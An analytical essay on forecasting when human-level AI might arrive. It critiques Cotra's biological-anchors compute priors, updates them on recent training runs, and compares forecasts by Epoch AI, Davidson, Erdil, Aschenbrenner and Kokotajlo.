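Cotra's mixture is not log-uniform. The three anchors with the lowest compute requirements carry 35% of the weight and the medium-horizon anchor brings the total to 65%, so the midpoint lies within the medium-horizon distribution. A log-uniform prior from 1e24 to 1e41 FLOP would put 41% of its probability at or below 1e31 FLOP, compared with 15% to 20% on a rough reading of Cotra's weights. Replacing her mixture with an even spread between its two most famous numbers therefore raises the probability of low compute requirements,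 even though people sometimes describe the log-uniform prior as the cautious choice.

Epoch AI used the approach in *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation would affect the economy. GATE relates the compute for training and running AI to the share of tasks that AI can do, an idea that Epoch credits partly to Cotra's work. Users can change the compute requirement for full automation. In an optional add-on, simulated investors start out unsure how much automation a given amount of compute will allow, and revise their beliefs as they see results.

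Erdil's evolutionary prior keeps the top of the range and does without horizons or parameter counts.

### What the lower end rests on

People learn professions using about 1e24 FLOP, which shows that this much computation can be enough given a sufficiently good learning procedure. This argument has a large gap, because a child starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped, and the 1e24 FLOP doesn't include the computation evolution used to produce that brain. An engineered system might also need less than 1e24 FLOP, since evolution was under no pressure to minimize the computation brains use.

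A forecaster who estimates the FLOP needed with today's algorithms has to start the range near the largest training run so far. Starting at 1e24 FLOP is too low, because GPT-4's training already used more than that. A lower end of 1e24 makes sense only in a prior about the best algorithms that anyone might eventually find.

Cotra had another reason to doubt that the compute requirement was close to the lifetime figure. If it were, AI companies were enormously undervalued, and the technology would go from adding hundreds of billions of dollars a year to adding hundreds of trillions almost at once. She did not claim that markets are always right or that technology always advances smoothly, but she expected that AI on the verge of such a jump would already have been earning much more than it was in 2020.

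### What the upper end rests on

Natural selection produced human intelligence through blind search. If engineers had to find the learning procedure the same way, they might need about as much computation as evolution used. On this view 1e41 is a rough upper limit, because any insight researchers have should reduce the computation they need.

There are good reasons to think the ceiling is too high. The size of animal populations depended on food and space, and nobody tuned it to save computation. Whether an animal left descendants was also partly luck, so reproduction was a very noisy measure of which brains were better. AlphaStar's entire training took less compute than the nervous systems of animals over evolutionary history performed in one second. Cotra accepted these points but left the anchor at 1e41, partly for simplicity and partly because her estimate might be too low in other ways.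 It leaves out whatever came before true neurons, and simulating the DNA of the simplest creatures might take more compute than simulating their nervous systems.

The upper end could also be too low because of a selection effect. Any intelligent species will find that evolution produced intelligence in its own history, however unlikely that was. If evolution usually fails to produce intelligence, our history was lucky, and repeating the search could take many times 1e41 FLOP.

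In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt estimated how much computation the sunlight that has reached the Earth could have powered. Erdil had earlier made a similar estimate using Landauer's principle, which gives the theoretical minimum energy for a computation. Real organisms are much less efficient than that, so Ahuja and Schmidt instead used the efficiency of the human brain, which gave an upper bound of 6e40 FLOP, and of the whole human body, which gave 2e40 FLOP. Their work is a draft from a part-time mentorship project, but both results are within an order of magnitude of 1e41, which is reassuring because the method is quite different.

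Their bounds are four to six orders of magnitude below the Landauer version, which implies that Erdil's calculation gave about 1e45 or 1e46. This is near the top of the 1e42 to 1e46 range inferred earlier from his probabilities, though the match may be a coincidence.

The difference between these ceilings matters less than one might expect. Take a lower end of 1e26 and ask how likely it is that 1e30 FLOP would be enough:

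- Upper end at 1e46: 20%
- Upper end at 1e41: 27%
- Upper end at 1e34: 50%

Estimates of the compute to attribute to ancient worms differ by five OOMs, but this changes the answer by only seven percentage points. Excluding evolution and setting the upper end of the range near the medium-horizon anchor nearly doubles the answer, so the debate should be about whether evolution belongs in the prior at all.

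### Whether biology says anything about machines

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, thinks brains and computers use computation so differently that the amount one uses puts no useful limit on the amount the other needs. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) recounts that Yudkowsky distrusted the anchors themselves and also expected new ideas to make the whole calculation irrelevant. For comparison, nobody could have built an airplane in 1900 by applying more of what people then knew, but by 1920 building one was routine.

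The evolution anchor is the easiest to criticize. Nearly all of the 1e41 is computation in creatures like worms, and it is hard to see what most of it contributed to human reasoning. Averaging it with other anchors doesn't fix this. Averaging helps with several noisy measurements of the same quantity, because their errors partly cancel. But Cotra's anchors are rival theories, and if the reasoning behind them is unsound, a weighted average of the six will be unsound too.

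Karnofsky (2021), in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, gave the most useful defense. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard, but valued the method for setting limits on the date rather than finding the date itself. The computation evolution wasted in worms does not undermine an upper limit, because if a search that wasteful would succeed at 1e41, a better one should succeed with less.

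This defense works for an upper bound but not for a log-uniform prior, because setting the ceiling too high lowers the probability of the values below it. The evolution anchor may justify saying that the requirement is probably under 1e41, but it gives no reason to think that 1e38 to 1e39 is as likely as 1e28 to 1e29, which a log-uniform prior assumes.

Yudkowsky's second point, about new ideas, has held up less well so far. Alexander argues that the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind has not arrived, and that progress since 2020 has come mostly from more compute and measurable gains in efficiency. Critics reply that reasoning models were such a change, since they let GPT-5 improve on GPT-4 without the usual hundredfold increase in training compute. Alexander acknowledges a bend in the trend around 2024 but considers it too small to matter on a scale of many OOMs. He seems right about the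 size, since Epoch AI estimates that reasoning training is equivalent to about one OOM of compute, which is trivial in a range of twenty OOMs, though noticeable when forecasting dates.

Yudkowsky had also argued that human-level AI would arrive before Cotra's median date, because people would find better methods first if existing ones were going to take until the 2050s. Alexander credits him with being broadly right, although the existing methods themselves turned out to be fast.

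### Whether so wide a range is worth having

Barnett accepts the anchors but questions how much anyone has learned from them. Before 2020 he thought advanced AI was very roughly 10 to 100 years away, and Cotra's work did not change his view much. His main complaint in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* is that, in forecasting dates, she spread the compute requirement over more than 20 OOMs but used single best guesses for falling hardware prices, better algorithms and growing budgets. Including uncertainty about those would make the forecast even wider. He also thought she expected hardware prices to fall too fast, halving every 2.5 years when recent history suggested about 3.5, so his corrected forecast was later as well as wider.

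A wide distribution can still exclude a lot. Barnett agreed that Cotra's work counts against forecasts that put AI centuries away, though few of the people he talked to had taken those forecasts seriously. Someone replying to his post pointed out that extra uncertainty widens the distribution in both directions, so it should also have raised the probability of advanced AI by 2030.

That reply looks very good in hindsight. According to Alexander, Cotra's published forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current median. He also quotes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, who had criticized the model as overconfident and for using fixed values for its core variables. Barnett was right that the model's uncertainty was too small, but he was wrong about the direction in which correcting it would matter.

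His objection is weaker when applied only to the compute range. A log-uniform prior over 20 OOMs is close to an admission of ignorance, but later evidence can update it. A forecaster who assigns 5% to each OOM can calculate exactly how much a new training run changed the forecast, which isn't possible for one who says only "10 to 100 years".

### What the 2026 reassessment found

Alexander revisited Cotra's forecast because its median, around 2052, no longer looked plausible to most people in the field. He attributes the failure mainly to her estimate of algorithmic progress, which was about 30% a year, while Epoch AI later estimated a threefold improvement each year. Cotra had based her estimate largely on a single study of image recognition, and had warned readers that she had spent less time on this part than on any other. Her forecasts of spending and hardware prices held up much better.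 She expected effective compute to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, but by Epoch's numbers it grew by a factor of 10.7.

When John Crox put Epoch's numbers into an updated version of Tom Davidson's model, the expected date for AGI moved to 2030. *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* describes how a previous attempt to adapt Cotra's model also produced earlier dates. Neither result required a narrower range of compute requirements.

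Faster growth in effective compute makes the dates less sensitive to errors in the anchors. At 10.7 times a year, effective compute gains about one OOM annually. If Cotra had picked the wrong horizon band and missed the requirement by three OOMs, the date would be wrong by about three years. At the 3.6 times a year that she assumed, the same mistake would shift the date by more than five years. Each figure holds only while growth continues at the stated rate.

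Alexander also points out that the extreme anchors roughly cancel. Keeping only the medium-horizon anchor and deleting the rest barely changes the model's estimates. This is a good defense of the median and no defense of the width. Two opposite errors can leave the middle of a distribution where it was and still put far too much probability at both ends, and a log-uniform prior consists of little except its ends. (He gives the evolution anchor as 1e45 FLOP. Cotra's own figure is 1e41.)

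His argument about the horizon anchors is less convincing. He notes that current models already manage tasks that take people hours, and concludes that the shortest horizon is "ruled out" because human-level AI evidently needs more than seconds. But Cotra's horizon is the length of the examples a model learns from, not the length of the tasks it can do, and short examples might be enough to teach long tasks. If a model that learned mostly by predicting the next word can work for hours, that supports the short-horizon anchor. Reinforcement learning complicates this, since developers now also train models on longer tasks. Even so, the evidence favors the lower end of the neural-network anchors, 1e31 over 1e38.

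David Schneider-Joseph, a reader of the reassessment, raised a different problem in a comment that Alexander passed on in *Open Thread 422*. It concerns the penalty that Cotra applied for machines being less efficient than brains. Schneider-Joseph quotes the penalty as about 2.5 OOMs, give or take one, and says it came from comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons had little to do with the state of AI in 2020 and would have given nearly the same penalty twenty years earlier or later. Alexander had not heard the point before and asked whether everyone had missed it.

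Cotra raised the running compute in the neural-network anchors by one OOM rather than 2.5, but the criticism applies to either number. She also cites comparisons of human technology with nature to explain the three-OOM shift in the lifetime anchor. Overestimating running compute by one OOM raises the training requirement by about two, because running compute enters her formula both directly and through the number of parameters.

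It also undermines the scale's label, because Cotra's requirements are supposed to apply to 2020. The training-data part of her formula does, since she took it partly from models of that period, but the efficiency penalty apparently isn't tied to any year. A forecaster who compares Grok 4 with her anchors therefore faces perhaps a few OOMs of uncertainty in addition to the uncertainty about how fast algorithms have improved.

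It is harder to say whether the range itself was wrong, because nobody has reached the milestone. Alexander finds that the anchors fit well with how far AI has come and how far it still seems to have to go. But an impression of the remaining distance is weak evidence for the anchors, which were supposed to measure that distance.

Frontier models provide a real test of the bottom of the range. Grok 4's training compute is equivalent to between 1e29 and 5e32 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, assuming that algorithmic efficiency has improved by 3x to 16x a year. Even the low estimate is ten times the lifetime anchor's median, yet no model has made the economy grow ten times as fast. The short-horizon median of 1e31 FLOP falls within the interval, so developers may or may not have passed it. The absence of faster growth is almost no help in choosing between the medium-horizon anchor and those above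 it, because forecasters would expect it whether the requirement was 3e34 or 1e41 FLOP.

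## Updating on the compute already spent, and turning the result into dates

A forecaster can now repeat the "not enough" update with real figures. If they take Grok 4's failure to automate remote work at face value, they can rule out every compute requirement up to 5e26 FLOP.

Call the largest run so far *c*, the lower end of the prior *L* and the upper end *U*. Under a log-uniform prior, the probability that the requirement lies above *c* is log(U/c) / log(U/L). The probability that it lies between *c* and some larger amount *C* is log(C/c) / log(U/L). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that *C* will be enough, given that *c* was not:

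P(C is enough) = log(C/c) / log(U/c)

The prior's lower bound cancels out of the update as long as it was below 5e26 FLOP, so arguments about the lifetime anchor no longer affect the answer.

With *c* at 5e26 and *U* at 1e41, the evolution anchor, 14.3 OOMs remain and each gets 7% of the probability. There are 3.3 OOMs between 5e26 and 1e30, so the chance that 1e30 FLOP will be enough is 23%. The median is halfway through the remaining OOMs, at 7e33 FLOP.

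The failure accounts for only part of that pessimism. A log-uniform prior from 1e24 to 1e41 already gave just 35% to requirements up to 1e30. Ruling out requirements below 5e26 removes 16% of the probability and lowers the 35% to 23%. The median rises by 1.35 orders of magnitude, half the width of the range removed.

The 23% falls within the 20% to 25% that Erdil gave Barnett for about 1e30 FLOP. Working backwards from a largest run of 5e26, his numbers correspond to an upper end between 1e40 and 1e43. (The range inferred earlier, 1e42 to 1e46, was higher because it started from 1e26.)

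His overall figure of 15% also allows for the chance that the compute-based view is wrong. If he saw no chance of success by 2030 in that case, 15% would mean he gave the view 60% to 75% weight. With the 50% weight he gave it in 2023, other routes would need a 5% to 10% chance of success by 2030. The formula leaves out this doubt because it assumes that some amount of compute below *U* is certain to work. A forecaster who shares the doubt has to apply it separately, as he did.

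### Softer versions of the cut

A developer could have enough compute and still fail, and a failed run is also evidence about requirements slightly above the compute it used. Two published forecasts account for this more carefully.

Cotra's 2020 update applied discounts that shrank as compute rose from 1e23 to 1e27 FLOP. It was based as much on what companies would have spent as on failed runs. AlphaStar cost about $1 million to train, and she thought companies would have paid far more if they had expected a transformative model. The absence of such a model was therefore also evidence about untried runs that someone could have afforded.

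Moving that four-OOM ramp up so that it starts at 5e26 would cut the chance for 1e30 from 23% to 11%. That is probably too large a cut today, because developers now spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a single run and have much less room to scale up on a whim than in 2020. A one-OOM ramp seems more reasonable, and it gives 20%.

In Epoch AI's interactive model, success arrives at random, at a rate that rises with the size of the training runs. If developers train at *F* FLOP and the requirement is *R*, the expected number of successes a year is (F/R)^0.3. The probability of a year without success is then 37% if *R* equals *F*, 61% if *R* is ten times *F*, and 2% if *R* is a hundredth of *F*. Epoch entered eight years of runs at 1e17 FLOP, two years at 1e23 and one year at 1e25.

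Applying the same rule to one year at 5e26, with an even prior from 1e24 to 1e41, gives a 19% chance that 1e30 is enough. Neither source contains these last two calculations, which apply the published methods to newer inputs. Softening the cut by a sensible amount seems to lower the probability by three or four percentage points, which is small next to the other uncertainties.

### The upper end drives the answer

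Removing the bottom of the range doesn't make the choice of upper end matter any less:

| Upper end (FLOP) | Share of each OOM | Chance that 1e30 is enough | Median requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e33 | 16% | 52% | 7e29 |
| 1e36 | 11% | 35% | 2e31 |
| 1e41 | 7% | 23% | 7e33 |
| 1e46 | 5% | 17% | 2e36 |

The size of the largest training run matters much less than the upper end of the range. If a developer has trained a model with 3e27 FLOP without announcing it, as the fivefold annual trend would suggest, and that model also fell short of human level, the chance that 1e30 FLOP is enough drops from 23% to 19%. Lowering the upper end from 1e41 to 1e36 FLOP instead raises that chance by 12 points. So a forecaster who says that 1e30 FLOP probably won't be enough because today's models have failed is really relying on a belief about the top of the range.

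The calculation also mixes units, because the 5e26 is in 2025 FLOP and Cotra's anchors are in 2020 FLOP. Converted to 2020 FLOP, Grok 4's training compute is between 1e29 and 5e32, which leaves fewer OOMs between it and 1e41. The chance that a run 2,000 times larger than Grok 4 (1e30 in 2025 FLOP) would be enough then rises to between 28% and 40%.

Defenders of the wide prior can reasonably reply that evolution's total compute can serve as a ceiling in any year. It measures a blind search that used no human algorithms, so better algorithms since 2020 don't change it. But this reply works only for the evolution anchor. Someone who takes the upper end from the neural-network anchors has to lower it as algorithms improve, because those anchors depend directly on how well the models of 2020 learned.

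### When scarce compute stopped being an explanation

Erdil thinks one of the more informative failures to reach human-level AI came when training compute passed a human lifetime's worth, about 1e24 FLOP. Until then, a shortage of compute could explain the whole gap between models and people. He told Barnett that the compute for running models had been short too, since individual AI chips had only recently reached a brain's estimated speed.

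That explanation now fails even if the brain's computation is two OOMs above the central estimate. A lifetime of computation would then come to 1e26 FLOP, and Grok 4's training compute is five times that. Anyone who still claims that more compute would eventually produce human-level AI has to concede that current software is much less efficient than the brain.

How much this should move other forecasters depends on what they believed before. Somebody who expected human-level AI to appear as soon as models matched the brain's compute was wrong and should update a lot. Cotra gave the lifetime anchor only 5%, even after moving it up three OOMs, so she had little probability to shift elsewhere. The argument also can't tell us how large the software gap is, because models trained with 1e24 FLOP should fall short of people whether the true requirement is 1e29 or 1e39.

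Erdil's view of how the gap will close further weakens the link to any single training run. He thinks researchers with more compute will discover new things to scale, as they did with reasoning models, and that one of these, rather than a bigger GPT, will eventually solve the remaining problems. If so, 1e30 FLOP partly measures how much searching the industry has been able to do. He also expects a shortage of cheap real-world data to hold back some tasks, because evolution had billions of years in the real world and AI companies have tight budgets. Those possibilities make up a large part of his upper tail, although a data shortage is hard to express in FLOP.

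### Davidson's version of the same update

In a study for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson based a forecast solely on how much effort has gone into AI and its lack of success so far. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and then heard only how many researchers there were, how much compute they used and whether AGI existed. He asked what that person should believe at the end of 2020. He calls the answer a semi-informative prior because it uses a little history and ignores how the technology works.

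Davidson started from Laplace's rule of succession. If a trial has an unknown chance of success and has failed *n* times in a row, the rule gives the next trial a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. After 64 failed years, that is 1/66 for the following year and about 20% by 2036. But the rule implies that someone in 1956 should have given a 50% chance of success in the first year. That is absurdly high, and it inflates every later estimate.

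Davidson therefore replaced the 50% with a first-trial probability that the forecaster has to choose. If it is 1/*X*, then under his preferred settings the chance that the next trial succeeds after *n* failures is 1/(*X* + *n*), and the first *X* trials together have roughly even odds of success. He looked at how often other ambitious research programs had succeeded, and favored values between 1/1,000 and 1/100 a year. A value of 1/300 gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036.

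That 4% comes from treating each calendar year as one trial. Counting trials by growth in researcher-years raises it to 8%. Counting them by growth in the compute used for the largest systems raises it to 15%, because he expected compute to grow so fast that many trials would occur before 2036. His combined estimate was 8%, and he found anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

Under both Davidson's method and the truncated prior, the failure to build AGI so far is weak evidence. Davidson concluded that anyone who gave AGI less than about a 5% chance of arriving by 2036 was mostly expressing a belief from before AI research began, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years. Similarly, pessimism under the log-uniform prior comes from the upper end of its range.

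After each failure, Davidson's rule lowers the probability of success on the next trial, while a log-uniform prior with a fixed upper end raises the probability of success in the next OOM. Under the log-uniform prior, the next OOM has a 7% chance of being enough today, 9% if 1e30 turns out not to be enough, and 50% if 1e39 isn't enough either. The 50% figure is not credible, since it follows from the prior's assumption that 1e41 will certainly be enough.

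A smooth version of Davidson's rule that starts at the same rate of 7% per OOM shows how much the fixed upper end matters. It gives a 19% chance that 1e30 FLOP is enough, nearly the same as before, but its median is 1e41, where the log-uniform prior has already reached 100%. These numbers only illustrate the shape of his rule, and he doesn't give them. Forecasters can therefore trust the figure for 1e30 much more than the log-uniform median, which depends on an implausibly sharp cutoff.

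### Converting FLOP into years

To turn a chance per OOM into a chance per year, a forecaster must assume how fast compute will grow. If 14.3 OOMs remain and the largest run grows by 0.7 OOM in a year, that year gets 5% of the probability.

Suppose the largest run is 5e26 FLOP at the start of 2026 and grows fivefold a year until 2030, in line with the recent trend. Suppose it then grows about 1.6-fold (0.2 OOM) a year, as chips improve but budgets stop rising quickly. The slower rate is only an assumption. On this path, the largest run reaches 3e29 FLOP in 2030 and, without better algorithms, the median requirement in about 2052.

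If better algorithms triple the value of each FLOP every year, they add almost half an OOM annually, and the median date becomes much earlier, moving to 2034. The table also includes a middle case in which algorithmic progress stops in 2030, which is roughly what Erdil fears would happen if researchers could no longer scale up their experiments.

| Upper end (FLOP) | No algorithmic progress | 3x a year until 2030 | 3x a year throughout |
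|---|---|---|---|
| 1e33 | 2032 | 2029 | 2029 |
| 1e36 | 2039 | 2030 | 2030 |
| 1e41 | 2052 | 2042 | 2034 |
| 1e46 | 2064 | 2055 | 2037 |

All twelve dates are calculated from the assumptions above, not taken from any source. Starting from an undisclosed run of 3e27 FLOP instead of 5e26 changes them only slightly. With an upper end of 1e41 FLOP, the first column moves to 2050 and the last to 2033.

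The dates in the last column are probably too early for the wider ranges, because they assume that algorithms keep improving threefold every year. That assumption can't hold for long, since effective compute would pass 1e41 in 2044 and human-level AI would be certain by then. Epoch AI's interactive model limits the total gain from algorithms, with a median limit of about five OOMs beyond 2023. At 3x a year, developers would reach that median limit around 2034.

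Two people can share the widest prior in this debate and still differ by 18 years about the median date if only one of them expects algorithms to keep improving. A wide range of compute requirements implies a late date only when combined with slow growth in effective compute after 2030.

### Why the chance per year peaks this decade

Without algorithmic progress, the illustration with an upper end of 1e41 gives about a 5% chance of human-level AI in each year until 2030, and 1.4% in each year after that. That adds up to 20% for the four years from 2026 to 2030 and 14% for the 2030s.

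Leopold Aschenbrenner makes this argument in an addendum to Situational Awareness, under the slogan "this decade or bust". He used to find it suspicious to put so much probability on this decade, since people in every period like to think theirs is special. He changed his mind when he decided to spread the uncertainty over orders of magnitude of effective compute instead of years. Moore's law, even at its best, delivered 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude per decade. He expects more than ten this decade, including algorithmic gains, followed by a long period of slow growth.

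He expects the slowdown mostly because developers can make some gains only once. Spending on a cluster can rise from millions of dollars to hundreds of billions or perhaps a trillion, but after that it can grow only about as fast as the economy. Chip designers have sped up chips by specializing them for AI and using less precise arithmetic, and most of those gains will have been made by 2030. He also expects progress in algorithms to slow once most of the available talent is working on them, though he is least sure about this.

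Besiroglu's estimate is similar. He told Patel that training compute had grown by nine or ten OOMs since AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that started the current boom. He thought there might be three or four left before data centers, power plants and chip factories took up a sizable share of world output. Under the truncated prior, three or four OOMs beyond 5e26 have a 21% to 28% chance of being enough. If they aren't enough, the remaining OOMs will have to come from economic growth and cheaper chips.

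This explains why Erdil put so much probability before 2030 even though his median was 30 years away, which had puzzled Barnett. Erdil agreed that his distribution was front-loaded, and Barnett said that his own was too, for the same reason.

The pattern also appears in forecasts with much earlier medians. Epoch AI's interactive model, with its 2023 settings, gives transformative AI a 57% chance by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100. It starts from a lower compute requirement, estimated from scaling laws, and caps the cost of a training run at between 0.014% and 1.5% of world output. In 2023 that range was about $16 billion to $1.7 trillion, while Epoch estimated that the largest training run had cost about $61 million. Its developers say the results are illustrative and aren't their overall view of when transformative AI will arrive.

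"Bust" is too strong, though, because a year can be the most likely one even when most of the probability lies later. In the illustration without algorithmic progress, 80% lies after 2030. Aschenbrenner says that readers can reasonably disagree about the median, and insists only that the most likely year should be around the end of the decade. His case also depends on algorithmic progress slowing down. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, the chance per year falls only from 8% to 5% after 2030, and the 2030s hold 47% of the probability, compared with 33% for the four years before.

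A bigger reason to doubt the peak is that growth might speed up again. Aschenbrenner thinks that millions of automated AI researchers could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. At 3x a year, a decade's progress is 4.8 OOMs, which would put a third of the remaining probability into one year, whenever that year came. In his April 2025 essay, Erdil gave about a 10% chance that, at some point in the following decade, algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold for at least a few months while the world's stock of AI chips no more than doubled. He thinks that a researcher's job is about as hard to automate as other remote work, and that researchers would run short of compute and data for experiments long before they ran short of ideas, though he calls these arguments "not very strong".

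### How Erdil reaches 2045

Erdil based his estimates of 30% by 2035 and 50% by 2045 on revenue and on the compute needed to run AI workers, not on a calculation like the ones above. With an upper end of 1e41 and no algorithmic progress, the illustration gives fairly close figures of 27% and 41%.

Erdil begins by estimating what employers pay for work that people could do remotely. Labor receives about 60% of US output, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of US wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year. Scaling up to the world and allowing for fewer such jobs elsewhere gives roughly $20 trillion a year. He takes NVIDIA's revenue as the best public measure of AI's economic weight. That revenue would reach $20 trillion a year in seven or eight years if its percentage growth rate didn't slow, but it would take centuries if it rose by the same dollar amount every quarter, as he thought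 it had since early 2023.

He considers centuries much too pessimistic and settles on a path in between, where the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles. He cites the internet boom as a precedent. Internet companies' combined revenue doubled every year during the 1990s, then grew about a tenth as fast. After inflation, it has doubled at most twice since 2000. The date depends on the exact percentage, but he says any allowance for a slowdown would lead to a forecast of more than a decade.

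The $20 trillion threshold is questionable because it assumes that employers would pay as much for chips as they now pay for people. If AI could do the same work for a tenth of the price, $2 trillion would be enough, and with revenue doubling every year, NVIDIA would reach that more than three years sooner.

Erdil would presumably reply with his other argument, that the first AI workers won't be cheap. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic but, by his estimate, less than ten times faster at the research tasks that agents had begun to do by 2025. He also calculated that the AI industry was earning about $10,000 a year per H100 (then a standard NVIDIA chip) or equivalent, which is close to world output per person. Revenue per chip hadn't risen since ChatGPT came out, even though the models had become far more capable.

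He therefore expects AI to overtake human work in economic importance around the time all AI systems together perform as much computation as all human brains. He estimates that if chip prices keep falling at their present rate, $10 trillion a year would buy about 1e26 FLOP per second in 20 years. That is about ten times the total for all human brains, so $1 trillion a year would roughly match them.

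These are strict conditions for the milestone. An AI able to do every remote job could exist well before the world has enough chips for it to replace every remote worker, let alone enough to match the brains of people who don't work remotely, such as farmers and children. The truncated prior is used to estimate when a developer could first train such a system, while Erdil's revenue and inference arguments are largely about when it could take over the work. That difference may explain some of the gap between his date and earlier ones.

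His stated dates have also moved, from about 2055 when he spoke to Barnett in March 2025 to 2045 when he spoke to Patel in April. He named no new evidence for this ten-year change within weeks, which suggests that his median is uncertain by at least that much. On the illustration's growth path without algorithmic progress, compute grows by two OOMs per decade after 2030, so moving the upper end of the range by four OOMs would produce the same shift.

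## Updating on what current models can do: the case for a narrow range

Critics of the wide range argue that the abilities of today's models make the highest compute requirements hard to believe. If full automation of remote work needed 1e38 FLOP, a model trained with about 1e27 FLOP would have had a hundred-billionth of the necessary compute, and its abilities in software and science would be hard to explain. The same abilities would be unsurprising if the requirement were 1e29. This evidence affects the whole range, unlike the failure to automate remote work.

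### The update in three bins

A log-uniform prior from Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP to the evolution anchor at 1e41 gives 23% to requirements up to 1e30, 28% to those between 1e30 and 1e34, and 49% to those above 1e34. If today's abilities are half as likely under a requirement in the middle range as under one in the lowest range, and a tenth as likely under one in the top range, multiplying each prior by its relative likelihood gives 0.23, 0.14 and 0.05. Normalizing these gives updated probabilities of 55%, 33% and 12%.

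The table repeats the calculation with other likelihoods, all of them invented:

| Likelihoods (lowest, middle, top bin) | Up to 1e30 | 1e30 to 1e34 | 1e34 to 1e41 | Median requirement (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 (abilities tell us nothing) | 23% | 28% | 49% | 7e33 |
| 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 47% | 28% | 25% | 3e30 |
| 1, 0.5, 0.1 | 55% | 33% | 12% | 5e29 |
| 1, 0.3, 0.01 | 72% | 26% | 2% | 1e29 |

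With likelihoods of 1, 0.5 and 0.1, the update has about the same effect as lowering the upper end of the range from 1e41 to 1e33. On the earlier growth path without better algorithms, the median date moves from about 2052 to 2031.

The tenfold difference in likelihood is spread over the nine OOMs between the centers of the lowest and top bins, so today's abilities become only about 22% less probable with each additional OOM. Applying that rate smoothly, without bins, gives almost the same answer (58%, 28% and 14%).

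If the middle bin's likelihood stays at 0.5, the top bin keeps more than a quarter of the probability only if its likelihood is above about 0.25. So a defender of the wide range can accept that the abilities are evidence against very high requirements, as long as the abilities are less than four times as probable if the requirement is low as if it is very high.

### Why the requirement might be so high

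How surprising today's abilities would be under a high compute requirement depends on why the requirement is high. Cotra's long-horizon anchor reaches 1e38 because each training example might have to last weeks or years. Someone who believed this in 2020 could still have expected models trained on short examples to do well at short tasks, so fluent text and brief programs are very weak evidence against it. Models' ability to work unattended for hours is much stronger evidence against it.

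The evolution anchor is high for a different reason. To treat 1e41 as the actual requirement is to assume that nobody will find a learning procedure much better than blind search. That assumption is hard to reconcile with models that learn dozens of skills from one fairly simple procedure.

But the requirement could also be high because one essential skill needs an enormous amount of compute, even if most others need little. Today's abilities would then be nearly as probable as under a low requirement. Suppose this explanation accounts for a third of the top bin's prior probability and has a likelihood of 0.7, while everything else in the bin has a likelihood of 0.05. The bin's average likelihood is then 0.27, and it keeps 26%. The critics' argument is strong against the reasons Cotra gave for very high requirements, but much weaker against the possibility of a missing skill.

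### What a trillion times more compute could buy

Kokotajlo challenged the top of the range by asking what could still go wrong with so much compute. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, he described five projects that people could have attempted with the ideas of 2020 and about 1e35 FLOP:

- scaling AlphaStar up to the size of a human brain, then training it on some 30,000 video games and the whole internet;
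- training a language model with 1e17 parameters on the world's text, audio and video, then organizing copies of it into bureaucracies that split jobs into small steps;
- evolving creatures in a detailed virtual world;
- automating engineering by searching through millions of simulated designs;
- building rough simulations of scanned brains and searching for versions that learn.

Kokotajlo thought each of these would probably produce something transformative within five years, and put the overall chance of transformative AI at 90%. His own reasoning led him to 99%, but he lowered it to allow for other people's views and things he hadn't thought of. Cotra's distribution gave roughly 50% to requirements up to 1e35. He said that even raising that to 80% would bring her median date forward by about ten years.

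His figure of 1e35 FLOP assumes 2020 algorithms. After five years of algorithmic progress at 3x to 16x a year, the equivalent with 2025 algorithms is between 1e29 and 4e32 FLOP. The log-uniform prior above 5e26 FLOP puts only 16% to 41% probability on requirements below those amounts, so anyone who puts 90% there, as he does, has to reject that prior.

Some readers objected that the numbers sound big but come with nothing to compare them to. One version of the bureaucracy project involves 100 million calls to the model, and nobody knows whether that is plenty or far too few. The brain-simulation project can be compared with a smaller case. One reader calculated that a scaled-down search for a working roundworm brain, which has 302 neurons, would take around 3e17 FLOP, or a few dollars' worth of compute, and asked why nobody had produced a convincing simulated worm. Kokotajlo replied that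 worms may be harder to simulate per neuron than people. He considered the brain-simulation project the least likely of the five to work, though still more likely than not.

For anyone who starts with an even prior, examples designed to use up twelve OOMs can raise the probability of requirements far below 1e35 as well as those near it, contrary to another objection. If requirements above 1e35 become less probable, the lost probability goes to all the lower ones in proportion to what they already had.

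The worm objection is more serious, because all but one of Kokotajlo's projects are guesses about systems that nobody has built, even at a small scale. His 90% therefore depends more on imagination than on what models have done. The exception is the language-model project, which extended a trend that GPT-3 had already followed.

### Counting in GPT-sized steps

By November 2023, more evidence was available. Cotra and colleagues report that Kokotajlo gave two reasons for centering his distribution a few orders of magnitude below Cotra's. He had become less interested in comparisons with brain size, and he expected a little training on long tasks to help a lot.

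In his example, a model might learn from 100 trillion short predictions and at most 100 million tasks that each last a million seconds, or about 12 days. If each prediction covers one second, the short and long parts both come to 1e14 seconds of experience, so the long tasks only double the total. If all 100 trillion examples had to last a million seconds, training would take 500,000 times as much experience as his mix, a difference of 5.7 OOMs.

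Cotra told him she now agreed on both points. In 2020 she had treated language models trained on short examples as one possibility among several, but by 2023 they looked to her like the default. She suggested asking how many jumps from "GPT-N to GPT-N.5", each about one order of magnitude, were left. This question starts from the best current model instead of from biology.

This could make a large difference. For example, the median of her short-horizon anchor was 1e31 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which is equivalent to between 1e25 and 4e28 FLOP with 2025 algorithms. Grok 4's training compute either already exceeded that amount or fell short of it by less than two orders of magnitude.

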